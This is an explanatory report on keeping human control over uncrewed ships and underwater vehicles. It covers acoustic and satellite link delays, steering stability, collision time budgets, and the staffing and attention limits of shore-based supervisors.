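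The researchers then moved both vehicles to the depth where sound travelled slowest, which should have channelled it between them. Reception at about 1 km rose to 17 and 15 packets, but at the two shorter distances it fell from 98 packets to 59 and from 78 to 35. When they simulated the conditions recorded during the trial, the same move removed more than 95% of the losses at about 1 km. The researchers attribute some of the variation in reception to the direction each vehicle was pointing. The trial is good evidence that the software works at sea, but it had so few runs that it is only weak evidence that changing depth fixes the link.

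Messages in the 960-metre run took about 1.5 seconds to arrive. Sound takes 0.64 seconds to travel that far under water, so the equipment and software more than doubled the delay.

Vertical links do much better, because a signal sent straight up meets fewer echoes. Cuji and colleagues cite a 2021 test by Shimura and others, whose title gives a result of over 600 kilobits per second times kilometres. That is equivalent to 100 kilobits per second from a depth of 6 km, which would send the 100-kilobyte photograph in 8 seconds. But the link requires a receiver roughly overhead and is still 40 times too slow for the video. Despite the trials of 2025 and 2026, live remote steering at range therefore still does not work over sound, and no modem can shorten the 13-second wait.

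### Light, cables and relays

Blue-green light passes through water better than other colours. *6G Mobile Communication Network* (2019) reports optical data rates on the order of 100 megabits per second, enough for many video streams, but only at very short range. Particles in turbid shallow water scatter light about a thousand times more strongly than air does, sunlight interferes, and two moving vehicles have to keep their beams aligned. Light is therefore useful for unloading data at a dock or beside another vehicle, but not for staying in contact with a vehicle as it crosses a bay.

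A fibre-optic cable solves both the delay and the data-rate problem, so a pilot can work a robot's arms by live camera. Light crosses 10 km of fibre in about 0.05 milliseconds. A heavier umbilical can also supply power. But the vehicle has to drag the cable, can't go beyond its length and needs a ship or submarine at the other end. The National Research Council judged that the high cost of a ship was justified for delicate work that needs human oversight, and saw untethered vehicles as attractive for routine surveys.

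A relay shortens the distance sound has to travel without tying the vehicle to a cable. A surface vessel or buoy receives messages through an underwater modem and passes them on by radio. If it stays directly above a vehicle 300 metres deep, the acoustic round trip takes only 0.4 seconds. In the La Spezia trial, an operator in a ship's laboratory sent a start command over Wi-Fi to a surface buoy, which passed it to the vehicles below. In *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018), a small USV relayed messages through a modem set for a maximum range of 3.5 km and rates of up to 13.9 kilobits per second.

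The British polar ship Sir David Attenborough and its daughter craft Erebus were to use acoustic signals to track and control several underwater vehicles during a survey of a Greenland glacier in summer 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *Sonardyne USBL Systems Set Sail on Glacier Climate Mission* (2026).

Vehicles within range of each other transmit through the same water, so they usually take turns. In *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research*, a lead vehicle polls the others in turn for their status, while a person follows the mission through a fixed beacon and can send only an order to abort. Polling ten vehicles 5 km away would take at least 67 seconds per round. An abort order is still a real form of human control, so some supervision is physically possible near a relay. However, a surface vessel has to follow the underwater one, and an enemy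 can see the surface vessel.

Nodes on the seabed avoid that exposure. They can pass messages to shore by cable, and some can serve as docks. By 2005 engineers had demonstrated a vehicle docking to download its data and recharge. But covering a square of sea 100 km on each side would take about 130 nodes with a 5.5 km range, and a vehicle that left the square would be out of contact again.

### Surfacing for a contact window

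A vehicle far from any relay has to surface to communicate. Once its antenna is above water, the vehicle can use the same satellite links as a surface vessel and correct its position by GPS, which does not work under water.

The X300, the 2.2-metre vehicle used at La Spezia, is an example of how much time and energy it takes to surface and dive again. It can dive to 300 metres, and its 1,200-watt-hour battery lasts 14 hours at its top speed of 5 knots, so it uses about 86 watts. If it climbs from full depth at that speed and at an angle of 30 degrees, it travels 600 metres and reaches the surface in almost 4 minutes. The climb and the return dive together take about 8 minutes and 11 watt-hours, or 1% of the battery.

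Each contact window takes about 13 minutes, including the climb, the dive and 5 minutes at the surface for messages and a position fix. One window an hour would use more than a fifth of the mission time, although the vehicle makes some headway while climbing and diving. Its supervisor would still be out of contact for 55 minutes of every hour, because the link works only at the surface. At the same speed and angle, a vehicle working at 3,000 metres would need 39 minutes for the climb alone.

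Surfacing also exposes the vehicle. A small hull is hard for ships to see, waves wash over its low antenna, and an enemy may spot it or locate its transmissions. The National Research Council suggested sending up a small module on a tether, so that the vehicle would not have to climb and less would show above the water.

### Under the ice

A vehicle can't surface beneath an ice shelf, the floating edge of an ice sheet. Up to 1,000 metres of ice cuts the water below off from outside contact, according to *Stochastic Guidance of Buoyancy Controlled Vehicles under Ice Shelves using Ocean Currents* (2024). In 2019 researchers let currents carry four floats beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica. The floats recorded ranging signals from three acoustic moorings at the shelf edge, but nobody steered them. All four came out after several months.

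Ran, a seven-metre UUV from the University of Gothenburg, explored the same cavity under its own power in 2022. Over 27 days it travelled more than 1,000 km back and forth beneath the ice and scanned its underside with sonar, according to the University of Gothenburg's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*. SciTechDaily's *Revolutionary Submarine Mysteriously Disappears Without a Trace* reports that it went as far as 17 km into the cavity. The National Oceanography Centre (2024) quotes the oceanographer Anna Wåhlin describing how Ran carried out its tasks for over 24 hours without communication. Her team had to plan each dive beforehand and wait for the vehicle to return.

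Even a short message could matter once Ran was back within range. At the end of an earlier 13-hour mission, drift ice had moved into its working area, so the team sent it a new surfacing position in open water, according to the University of Gothenburg's *A pioneer goes beneath the doomsday glacier*.

In early 2024 Ran went back under Dotson and did not appear at its meeting point. Searches with acoustic instruments, a helicopter and drones found nothing, the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration reports. The team had completed more than 40 missions under ice before this one. Nobody knows what went wrong or whether a link would have saved the vehicle, but without one the team could not notice the problem or respond to it. The university has ordered a successor, Ran II, for delivery in the winter of 2026/2027, according to its notice *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*.

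Magnetic signals may help under thinner ice. *Researchers tune into Arctic under-ice sounds and test through-ice communication* (Gaines, 2026) describes a test in which MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, sent data through the ice of an Alaskan lagoon with a prototype magnetic modem from the company Havguard. Cosimo and colleagues describe magnetic links as robust but slow and very short in range. Such links might connect a vehicle to a receiver on the ice directly above it, but reaching a vehicle 17 km inside an ice-shelf cavity would be much harder.

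## How delay and lost contact break remote steering

Even with a working link, a vessel can be hard to steer from shore because the operator sees it as it was a moment ago. The effect of this delay depends mostly on how quickly the vessel turns.

### Why a delayed loop oscillates

Suppose a boat's bow drifts left. The operator turns the rudder right, but the delayed picture still shows the bow pointing left, so the operator adds more rudder. By the time the picture shows the boat back on course, the bow has swung past it. The operator then corrects in the other direction, again too late. With enough delay, each swing is larger than the last.

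Control engineers express the limit as a delay margin, the extra delay a steering loop can take before its swings stop dying away:

delay margin = phase margin / crossover frequency

The crossover frequency describes how quickly the loop corrects errors. At this frequency, a correction is as large as the error that caused it. If the correction also arrives half a cycle late, it pushes the bow further off course. The phase margin is the additional lag that would bring the loop to that half-cycle delay, expressed as an angle in radians for the formula.

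A steering loop with a phase margin of 60 degrees can tolerate a delay of up to a sixth of a cycle at its crossover frequency. For a fast boat with a crossover frequency of 2 radians per second, a cycle lasts 3.1 seconds, so the limit is about 0.5 seconds. For a large, slow ship at 0.05 radians per second, a cycle lasts 126 seconds and the limit is about 21 seconds.

Remote steering depends on the total delay, which includes the picture's trip to shore, the operator's reaction time and the command's trip back. If the operator takes 0.3 seconds to react, the fast boat has only 0.2 seconds left for the link and the video equipment. That rules out a geostationary satellite, whose round trip takes at least 0.48 seconds. On the large ship, if the operator takes 3 seconds to notice a drift, 18 seconds are still left for everything else.

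In practice, the delay has to stay well below the margin. When the delay is half the margin, the vessel still settles on its course, but only after several swings. An operator can tolerate more delay by correcting more gently, which lowers the crossover frequency. At a crossover frequency of 1 radian per second, the fast boat could tolerate a full second of delay, but it would respond half as quickly to a wave that knocks it off course.

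Under water, the acoustic round trip to a vehicle 10 km away takes 13 seconds, so a control loop with the same phase margin needs a cycle of at least 80 seconds. At that rate, an operator could at most make small changes to the heading of a slowly cruising vehicle.

### Moving and waiting

People faced with a long delay tend to stop steering continuously. In the 1960s William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked volunteers to grasp a small block with a simple mechanical hand that moved in two directions. They delayed the hand's response by 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) reports that most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy, in which they made a movement without feedback, waited to see the result, and made the next one.

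This strategy avoids oscillation, because the operator never corrects an error that an earlier command is already fixing. The cost is time. The total time T is roughly

T ≈ T₀ + N (r + d)

where T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N is the number of waits, r is the reaction time (about 0.2 seconds) and d is the delay. A task with five waits takes about 17 seconds longer at a delay of 3.2 seconds.

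Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested whether the result held for a manipulator that could move and turn like a human arm. He created a 3.5-second delay by running video tape from one recorder to another. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and lowered a plate over a peg. They could do all three tasks, and their times again rose in proportion to the number of waits. Delay most affected the final positioning, which required the most precision.

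If each wait lasts a full round trip, the best way to save time is to wait less often. The operator can send a goal, such as "grasp the block", and leave the small corrections to a controller beside the hand, where feedback arrives without delay. This is supervisory control, which Ferrell and Sheridan distinguished from direct control in their early work.

Move-and-wait also works less well at sea than in a laboratory. A mechanical hand stays still while the operator waits, but a ship at 20 knots travels 36 metres in 3.5 seconds. Wind and current push the ship even when its engines are stopped. An operator can wait safely only if the vessel has enough clear water around it or can hold its own position.

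### Steering tests on land and at sea

Land vehicles become difficult to steer at short delays. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people drove a small mobile robot under six levels of delay. Their first significant slowdown came between 200 and 300 milliseconds, and their accuracy fell as the delay grew. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) cites experiments with cars in which people could generally steer when the picture took less than 100 milliseconds to reach them, but steering was nearly impossible above 500 milliseconds.

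Lager, Topp and Malec (2020), in *VR Teleoperation to support a GPS-free Positioning System in a Marine Environment*, argue that ships are better suited to remote operation than cars or aircraft because decisions at sea take seconds or minutes. They gave 16 people a virtual view from a boat over a simulated satellite link. To save data, the link carried a new panoramic image only every ten seconds, plus a sharper view in one direction every second. The participants significantly improved the boat's estimate of its position by pointing at landmarks. However, they worked from a recording and did not steer, so the study mainly supports using infrequently updated images for supervision.

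Sasaki and Okazaki (2017), in *Development of Telexistence on a Ship by Using Satellite Communication*, tested steering over a satellite link on Shioji Maru, a 49.9-metre training ship. An officer on the bridge called out rudder orders, and a helmsman, who for safety sat in another room on the same ship, carried them out over the link. Speech recognition, the satellite and speech output together added about 1.5 seconds of delay in each direction. A 20-degree change of course took 80 seconds and overshot by 2.8 degrees.

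The researchers then let a computer on board move the rudder as soon as it recognised the officer's order, while the order was still on its way to the helmsman. The turn now took 60 seconds and overshot by 1.0 degree. The ship was controllable with the delay and handled better once the first rudder movement no longer depended on the link. But the researchers compared only one turn with each system, and the officer giving the orders could see the sea directly, whereas a person ashore would also have had to judge the turn from a delayed picture.

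In August 2017, the Finnish maritime technology company Wärtsilä had an operator ashore in San Diego control a supply vessel off Scotland, 5,000 miles (8,000 km) away, FreightWaves' *Wärtsilä successfully tests remote control of supply vessel* reports. The company said the test went as planned. Riviera's *Svitzer tackles tug remote control challenges* reports that the operator took the vessel through four hours of manoeuvres over satellite broadband, using both a joystick and dynamic positioning. Dynamic positioning is an onboard computer system that holds a vessel's position and heading, so for part of the test the fastest corrections did not have to travel over the satellite link.

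The Japanese shipping company NYK relied even less on quick commands when it tested a tug on a 12 km trip in Tokyo Bay. An operator about 400 km away used the tug's cameras and sensors to plan a route and avoid other vessels, and the captain on board approved the plans. Delay hardly affects such a plan, but the trial still revealed problems with ship-to-shore communication, according to Splash247's *NYK tugboat makes remote navigation landmark voyage across Tokyo Bay*.

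A remote-control link can meet its delay limit and still fail, as a German harbour trial showed. Bokern, Piotrowski and Steidel (2025), in *Advancing Remote Control Capabilities for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, linked a test boat to a remote operations centre over two mobile networks. Control messages took an average of 0.28 seconds over 5G and 0.63 seconds over the older LTE standard, both within the 1 second allowed for control by the guideline they used. But the LTE link lost 15 to 24% of its video packets, compared with 3 to 5% on 5G, and it failed completely when a second control station joined.

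The guideline's limits suit a slow ship better than a fast boat. A link with a 1-second control delay would meet the guideline, but that delay would be at least twice the fast boat's delay margin. The usual remedy is to let an onboard autopilot hold the heading, so the operator only has to choose it.

### Predictive displays

A predictive display shows the operator where the vehicle is expected to be when a command takes effect. It calculates this from the last known position, the commands already sent and a model of how the vehicle moves. The idea dates from the early space age. Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn (1966), in *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay*, tested such an aid with 30 people who drove a vehicle with a 2.6-second delay, about the time a radio signal takes to reach the Moon and return.

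Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues (2026), in *Every Move You Make*, compared delayed video alone with three added displays. Using each setup, 24 beginners drove a simulated robot across lunar terrain with a round-trip delay of 2.56 seconds. One display showed when commands would take effect, another drew the predicted path, and the third drew that path with a band for possible errors.

Drawing the path cut the median time from 210 to 135 seconds and the median number of move-and-wait pauses from five to one, and all 24 participants reached the target within the five-minute limit. Showing only the timing of commands did not help. The error band made the task feel easier but did not make people significantly faster, perhaps because it gave them more to interpret. The study is good evidence that people need to see where their commands will take the vehicle, at least when they are new to the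 task and the ground stays still.

Other vessels are harder to predict because the display has no information about what their crews will do. This makes little difference over a few seconds. If a ship at 20 knots starts a hard turn with a radius of 574 metres just after the last picture, it will be less than a metre from its predicted straight-line position after 3 seconds. After 60 seconds it will be about 320 metres away, which is more than the length of most ships. Small boats can turn much more tightly, so the prediction goes wrong sooner.

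A predictive display can make up for satellite delay in most traffic, but it can't replace the live picture for long if contact is lost. Its image may also keep moving smoothly after contact fails, which can hide the failure from the operator.

### Two ships meeting head-on

Two ships approaching each other at 20 knots close the distance at 40 knots. If they are 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) apart, they will meet in 270 seconds. Under the collision regulations (COLREG), each should turn to starboard so that they pass port side to port side. In this example, one ship has no crew and the other fails to turn.

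The turning radius of 574 metres is for a simulated cargo ship 171.8 metres long, at the largest rudder angle tried in *Estimating Critical Latency Affecting Ship’s Collision in Re-Mote Maneuvering of Autonomous Ships* (Yim and Park, 2021). To move a quarter of a nautical mile (463 metres) to the side, the ship has to follow that circle for about 790 metres, which takes 77 seconds at 20 knots. Allowing another 13 seconds for the rudder and hull to respond brings the total to 90 seconds.

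The time a person needs is less certain. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites takeover times of more than 20 seconds in simple scenarios and of minutes in a survey about merchant ships. The table assumes that a person takes 60 seconds to understand the scene and 20 to decide. It also assumes 30 seconds for the ship's sensors to detect the other vessel and raise an alarm, and 3 seconds of satellite delay, as on Shioji Maru.

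| Step | Satellite delay only | One-minute dropout | One-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the other ship | 30 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Send data and commands | 3 s | 63 s | More than an hour |
| Understand the scene | 60 s | 60 s | Not reached |
| Decide | 20 s | 20 s | Not reached |
| Turn clear | 90 s | 90 s | Not reached |
| Left of 270 s | 67 s | 7 s | None |

Satellite delay takes about 1% of the available time. A one-minute dropout that starts with the alarm uses almost all the spare time, but it would do no harm if it started after the ship had received the command to turn. In the hour-long outage, the ships meet more than 55 minutes before anyone ashore can see them.

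The time an operator needs to understand the scene matters as much as the dropout. An operator who needs three minutes is 50 seconds too late even over a perfect link, and removing the satellite delay would recover only 3 of those seconds. An operator who was already watching and needs just 10 seconds gains almost enough time to make up for the dropout. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* reports a similar effect in an experiment whose 32 participants did worse when they had 20 seconds to step in instead of 60.

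Slower ships have more room for error. At 10 knots each, the two ships meet in 540 seconds. They take longer to turn at that speed, but the operator still has about 200 seconds to spare after a one-minute dropout. A fast, low boat can have far less time. If it travels at 35 knots and detects an oncoming 20-knot ship 1 nautical mile away, they meet in 65 seconds. The boat can turn faster than a ship, but an operator who needs a minute to understand the scene has almost no time left to order the turn.

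Yim and Park's simulations gave similar results. They calculated how late a ship could start its turn and still avoid hitting the other vessel. On average, this critical delay ranged from about 7 seconds at the highest speed in the tightest of four scenarios to almost 13 minutes at the lowest speed in the most open one. Satellite delay alone is shorter than even the lowest of these averages. In the tightest scenario, however, a one-minute dropout at the wrong moment exceeds the critical delay at every speed tested, and the operator also needs part of that time to decide what to do.

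Satellite delay alone rarely prevents a person from controlling a slow ship in open water. Lost contact and the time a person needs to understand the scene are much larger problems, and a faster link solves neither. The case for direct human control is weakest when the vessel is fast or traffic is close, because even a short dropout can last longer than the time available to react.

Engineers of remotely driven cars have reached a similar view about the connection. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, consider it almost impossible to guarantee a sufficiently reliable one. They propose allowing remote driving only where the vehicle can bring itself to a low-risk stop if the connection fails. The vehicle would have to take its surroundings into account, because a car that brakes in its lane may be hit from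 behind. Stopping blindly is also a poor plan for the ship in the example, because it would keep gliding towards the other vessel. To avoid the collision during an outage, the ship has to recognise the danger and turn by itself.

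## The people who keep watch from shore

Even if the link to an uncrewed ship never failed and added no delay, someone ashore would still have to be alert at the screens when the ship needed help, which might be at four in the morning after three quiet weeks.

### Filling one seat

A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 1,750 of them. Keeping one seat filled at all times therefore takes five people. This figure leaves out supervisors and assumes that nobody needs relief for meals, training or illness. If such absences take up a tenth of everyone's working hours, the number rises to between five and six.

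A remote operations centre also needs several kinds of staff. EMSA, the European Union's maritime safety agency, has proposed separate roles for navigators who would monitor a fleet's voyages, engineers who would monitor its technical systems, and an operations control team that could take direct control of a ship on demand. Filling one seat of each kind day and night takes 15 people, or 2.5 per ship for a fleet of six.

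Night shifts are another difficulty. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019) reports that MUNIN, a European research project on uncrewed merchant ships, suggested sharing the ships among centres around the world so that everyone worked in daylight. Together, the centres would still have to staff each seat for 8,760 hours a year, and control of each ship would pass between centres at least twice a day.

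### Long, uneventful watches

A person in the seat may still not be paying attention. In an experiment published in 1950, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock that skipped a second at random intervals and note every skip. Arholm reports that their performance fell sharply after about 30 minutes. If operators had to alternate half an hour at the screens with half an hour elsewhere, staffing one seat would take ten people instead of five.

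Mackworth's result may not apply strictly to a ship's supervisor, because a clock face is duller to watch than a ship's surroundings. But the supervisor may wait weeks for something to happen.

People also stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. Arholm cites several experiments on this. May, Molloy and Parasuraman found in 1993 that the more reliable an automated system was, the less likely people were to notice when it failed. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a flight task an automated aid and trained them not to trust it completely. These participants still relied on the aid when it failed, and overall they did worse than people who had no aid. In a 2018 maritime test with 12 participants, Pazouki and colleagues found that all but one of those without specific training missed a failure that set off no alarm.

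Better automation may therefore prevent fewer accidents than one would expect from its failure rate. If a new autopilot fails half as often as the old one, but its supervisor misses 40% of the failures instead of 20%, just as many go unnoticed. Hiring experienced captains may not help either. In a 1994 experiment by Riley, pilots relied on automation more than students did, even though the task had nothing to do with flying. They seemed to have carried over airline-style habits.

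### Regaining an understanding of the situation

An alarm can bring back an operator's attention, but the operator then needs time to understand what is happening. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues estimated this time in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025) by asking captains of crewed ships. When the officer on watch calls a captain to the bridge, the captain is in much the same position as a remote operator. Both have to find out quickly why a ship that has been running without them needs help.

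The researchers surveyed 47 captains, who reported taking an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes on a routine call. At 18 knots, a ship travels about 1.6 km in 2.9 minutes. The longest time any captain reported for an emergency was 10 minutes. Captains with more experience did not report shorter times. In the most stressful calls they could remember, the captains had an average of 8.1 minutes to deal with the problem and used 3.1 of those minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation.

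These figures come from memory, and they include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a desk does not make. But a captain also gets a spoken briefing from a colleague who has been watching. Of the 37 captains who rated their most stressful call, 27 judged the officer's handover effective, but only 18 judged the bridge alarms effective. An operator working alone has only the alarms and displays, so three minutes could be too high or too low an estimate for someone ashore.

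The Shore Control Lab at NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, measured takeovers directly in the 32-person experiment mentioned earlier. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* and *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) both report on it. The participants, half of them licensed navigators and half gamers, supervised simulated 8.4-metre passenger ferries crossing a city canal at 3 knots. When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass. This left the ferry in the path of a second boat, which the automation did not respond to, so the participant had to take over before the two collided.

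The researchers varied the time available (20 or 60 seconds), the number of ferries and whether the system sent a warning. The table shows the share of participants who took over in time:

| Task | Warning | With 20 seconds | With 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ferry, light traffic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| One ferry, light traffic | No | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, heavy traffic | Yes | 75% | 100% |
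| Three ferries, heavy traffic | No | 0% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from only a few trials, and the people overseeing three ferries also had more traffic to watch, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty came from the extra ferries.

Some people took over in time but left themselves little room. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if each boat was still farther from the ferry than the two vessels' combined length, about 15 metres. Using a statistical model of the results, they estimated that 69% of takeovers were adequate when people had 60 seconds and 20% when they had 20 seconds.

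In the experiment, navigators did no better than gamers. People who had watched for 30 minutes instead of 5 were more bored, but this had only minor effects on their performance. This result is mildly reassuring about long watches, although a real shift lasts for hours and people in an experiment usually expect something to happen.

### How many vessels one person can supervise

Researchers who study teams of robots use the term fan-out for the number of vehicles that one person can keep running:

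fan-out = (time a vessel can be left alone / time each intervention takes) + 1

If a vessel can run for 55 minutes without help and each intervention takes 5 minutes, the fan-out is 12. While the first vessel runs by itself, the operator helps the other 11 in turn and gets back to the first just as it needs help again.

This schedule leaves the operator no spare minute. It works only if the vessels need help in strict rotation and no intervention runs over. In practice, some calls for help come close together, so some vessels have to wait. The simplest queueing model assumes that calls arrive at random and that the length of an intervention varies randomly around its average:

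average wait = (λ / μ) / (μ − λ)

Here λ is the number of calls per minute and μ is the number the operator can handle per minute. Six vessels make about six calls an hour, so λ is about 0.1. Interventions take 5 minutes, so μ is 0.2. Calls wait an average of 5 minutes, even though the operator is free half the time.

For a small fleet this is an overestimate, because a vessel that is already waiting can't make another call. The table takes this into account:

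| Vessels | Share of time the operator is busy | Calls that find the operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0% | None |
| 3 | 25% | 17% | 0.9 minutes |
| 6 | 48% | 40% | 2.9 minutes |
| 12 | 84% | 79% | 11 minutes |

A wait of 2.9 minutes might not matter for a slowly developing engine fault, but it would be more than twice the 67 seconds the operator had to spare in the head-on meeting described earlier. Operators can shorten the most dangerous waits by dealing with collision risks before routine calls. But a storm can cause trouble for all six vessels at once, and the last one then waits 25 minutes.

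The length of an intervention should also include the time the operator needs to understand the situation. If this takes 3 minutes and the intervention itself takes 5, the fan-out falls from 12 to just under 8. The fan-out also depends on where the vessels are. A ship that can run for hours without attention in the open ocean may need it every few minutes near a port, so an operator may have to hand over some ships when others approach port.

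The MUNIN project proposed that one operator monitor six ships. Each hour, the operator would look closely at each ship in turn for 5 minutes, then keep a general watch on all six for 30 minutes. Arholm points out that MUNIN's report does not explain how the project chose or tested the figure of six ships, and that it marks the results as inconclusive.

Arholm studied the question at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. Thirteen people with maritime experience each supervised one, three or six simulated cargo ships in four half-hour sessions. Three sessions included an incident without an alarm, such as a rudder failure or another ship breaking the collision rules. People with six ships reported a higher workload and a poorer understanding of the situation than people with one. They took an average of 52 seconds to react, compared with 37 seconds for people with one ship and 25 for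 people with three, but with four or five people in each group, these differences in reaction time were not statistically significant.

The participants' own sense of how well they understood the situation was also a poor guide to how far their ships stayed from other vessels. The two had no significant relationship in the incident where Arholm compared them. Arholm could have missed a real relationship with so few participants, but a centre should not count on its operators to notice when they have too many ships.

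A Japanese test had a more encouraging result. In *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS*, Murai (2026) had a captain monitor four ships at once from replayed voyage data, while sensors tracked the captain's eyes and heartbeat. The captain's mental workload stayed stable, and where the captain looked depended on how crowded the waters were. But nobody can intervene in a replay, so the test left out the hardest part of the job, helping one ship while the others sail on. Murai also lists the skill of combining data that reach the centre with different delays, which operators of a single ship need less often.

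Commercial companies are adding vessels one at a time. Workboat365 reports that the Norwegian company Massterly received approval in July 2025 to operate one vessel from shore, and in October to operate two per operator. It then began the three-vessel trial described earlier. Christensen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published demonstration of one person reliably supervising several vessels under realistic conditions. Neither the Norwegian trial, which still has crews aboard, nor the Japanese replay provides such a demonstration.

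### The supervisor who rarely acts

Supervisors who are bored, trust the automation and need minutes to understand a problem may be little more than a formality. Researchers who work on human control at sea accept much of this objection. Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* warns that an override button gives only the appearance of control if the operator lacks the information, understanding or opportunity to use it. Stig Ole Johnsen, a senior scientist at NTNU, adds that people have to step in when they are least engaged. These researchers argue that good displays, training and clear authority can make the supervisor useful.

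The NTNU ferry experiment supports the case for warnings. Among people with three ferries and 20 seconds to act, a warning raised the share who took over in time from none to three-quarters. But the automation can only send a warning if it detects a problem. In Pazouki's test, the failure came without a warning, and most of the untrained participants missed it.

False alarms also make warnings less useful. Suppose a vessel has a real emergency once every 1,000 hours and its system gives two false alarms a day. The operator gets about 83 false alarms for every real one, and has good reason to doubt the next alarm. Designers can make the system less sensitive, but then some real warnings come later or not at all.

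The captains' preference for a colleague's briefing suggests that a better alert would include what has gone wrong, how much time is left and what the ship is about to do. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies and found that operators' unsafe actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. They recommend showing how close another ship will pass and when, along with the collision rule the automation is following. They also propose software that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts how much it explains, so that a busy operator does not get a long explanation.

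Better workstations may help too. In a simulated naval operation that included USVs, MARIN found that participants had a lower workload and performed better when they had specialised workstations and technical support from a remote team. Because participants had both, the result does not show how much the workstations contributed.

Practice is harder to provide because emergencies are rare. At one emergency every 1,000 hours, a single vessel has about nine a year, or fewer than two for each of the five people who share the seat. If they supervised six vessels, each person would handle 10 or 11 a year, about as many as the captains in Wróbel's survey remembered from their whole careers. A larger fleet therefore gives operators more practice but makes vessels wait longer for help. Simulator training can provide the practice without the longer waits.

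Ocean Autonomy gives the 2009 emergency landing on the Hudson River as an example of what preparation can achieve. A bird strike disabled both engines of an airliner shortly after take-off, and its pilots had only minutes to respond. Their success is good evidence for training and cockpit design. But they were already in the cockpit flying the aircraft, so it is weaker evidence of how well someone ashore would respond to an emergency after watching six ships since midnight with nothing going wrong.

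Adding suitable activities may help keep operators alert, as Cheng and colleagues suggest. MUNIN's hourly close check of each ship would have had a similar effect.

How much a supervisor adds to safety therefore depends on the type of emergency. Neurohr and colleagues describe an EMSA risk-assessment method that identifies when the remote operations centre would have to step in and what information it would need, taking into account the operator's response time and workload. By that standard, a supervisor is a much better safeguard against an engine that overheats over half an hour than against a collision 20 seconds away.

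## What constant contact costs an operation

Constant contact may not be worthwhile even with a working link and an alert supervisor. It takes power, radio transmissions and people's time, all of which autonomy was meant to save. Supporters usually claim six advantages for autonomy: more vessels per operator, faster reactions, lower cost, longer endurance, secrecy, and access to waters where links fail. Some of these only require people to pay less attention to the vessel, but others require it to be out of contact, which is much harder to combine with human control.

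### Vessels per operator, speed and cost

The US Navy's uncrewed fleet is growing too fast for one operator per boat. It went from four small uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) to hundreds during 2025, according to Fletcher's *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* (2026). Stassis's *US Navy unmanned surface vessel fleet to grow sevenfold in Indo-Pacific* (2026) reports that Captain Garrett Miller, who leads the group that brings USVs into the fleet, expects thousands in the Indo-Pacific by 2030, along with more than 30 medium vessels. As of November 2026, the Navy planned to have 30 medium vessels by the end of 2028, according to Defense Daily's *2028 Target for U.S. Navy to Receive 30 MUSVs*.

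At five people per seat, 1,000 boats with an operator each would need 5,000 operators. MarineLink's *When it Comes to Autonomous Boats* points out that operators who sail on a warship also need bunks, food and support staff. It describes a demonstration in which one person directed three boats as they swarmed a target. At that ratio, the 1,000 boats would need about 1,700 operators. The saving depends on how seldom a person has to act, so it would be the same even if every boat reported its position every second.

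A boat can also react quickly while someone watches it, as long as its software can start a turn without waiting for permission and any correction comes afterwards. The Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI) uses Wave Gliders, small USVs that turn wave motion into thrust, in roughly this way. People send them waypoints through a web application, and the SV3 model avoids ships by itself, according to MBARI's *Wave Glider*.

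Uncrewed vessels cost less partly because their hulls don't need room for people, and this remains true when someone supervises them from shore. Greg Avicola, programme manager of the US prototype Defiant, told reporters that the vessel is no wider than its largest piece of hardware requires because it has no passengers (The Washington Times, 2025).

Autonomy can also make a boat more expensive. In August 2025 Reuters reported, in an article carried by TRT World, that Ukraine's mainly remote-controlled sea drones cost close to $250,000 each, while the autonomous speedboats the US wanted cost up to a few million dollars. During a US test off California in July 2025, one boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. In a test weeks earlier, a boat being towed suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. A person with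 direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error. Until the software improves, close human supervision may cost less than losing boats.

### An energy budget for a Wave Glider

Constant contact can also limit endurance, because the link uses power even when nobody is looking at the screen. A Wave Glider can stay at sea for up to a year. Its solar panels produce a nominal maximum of 192 watts, but its average continuous power is only 5 to 20 watts, according to Liquid Robotics' *The Wave Glider* (2019). Even 20 watts around the clock uses only as much energy each day as the panels produce in 2.5 hours at full output.

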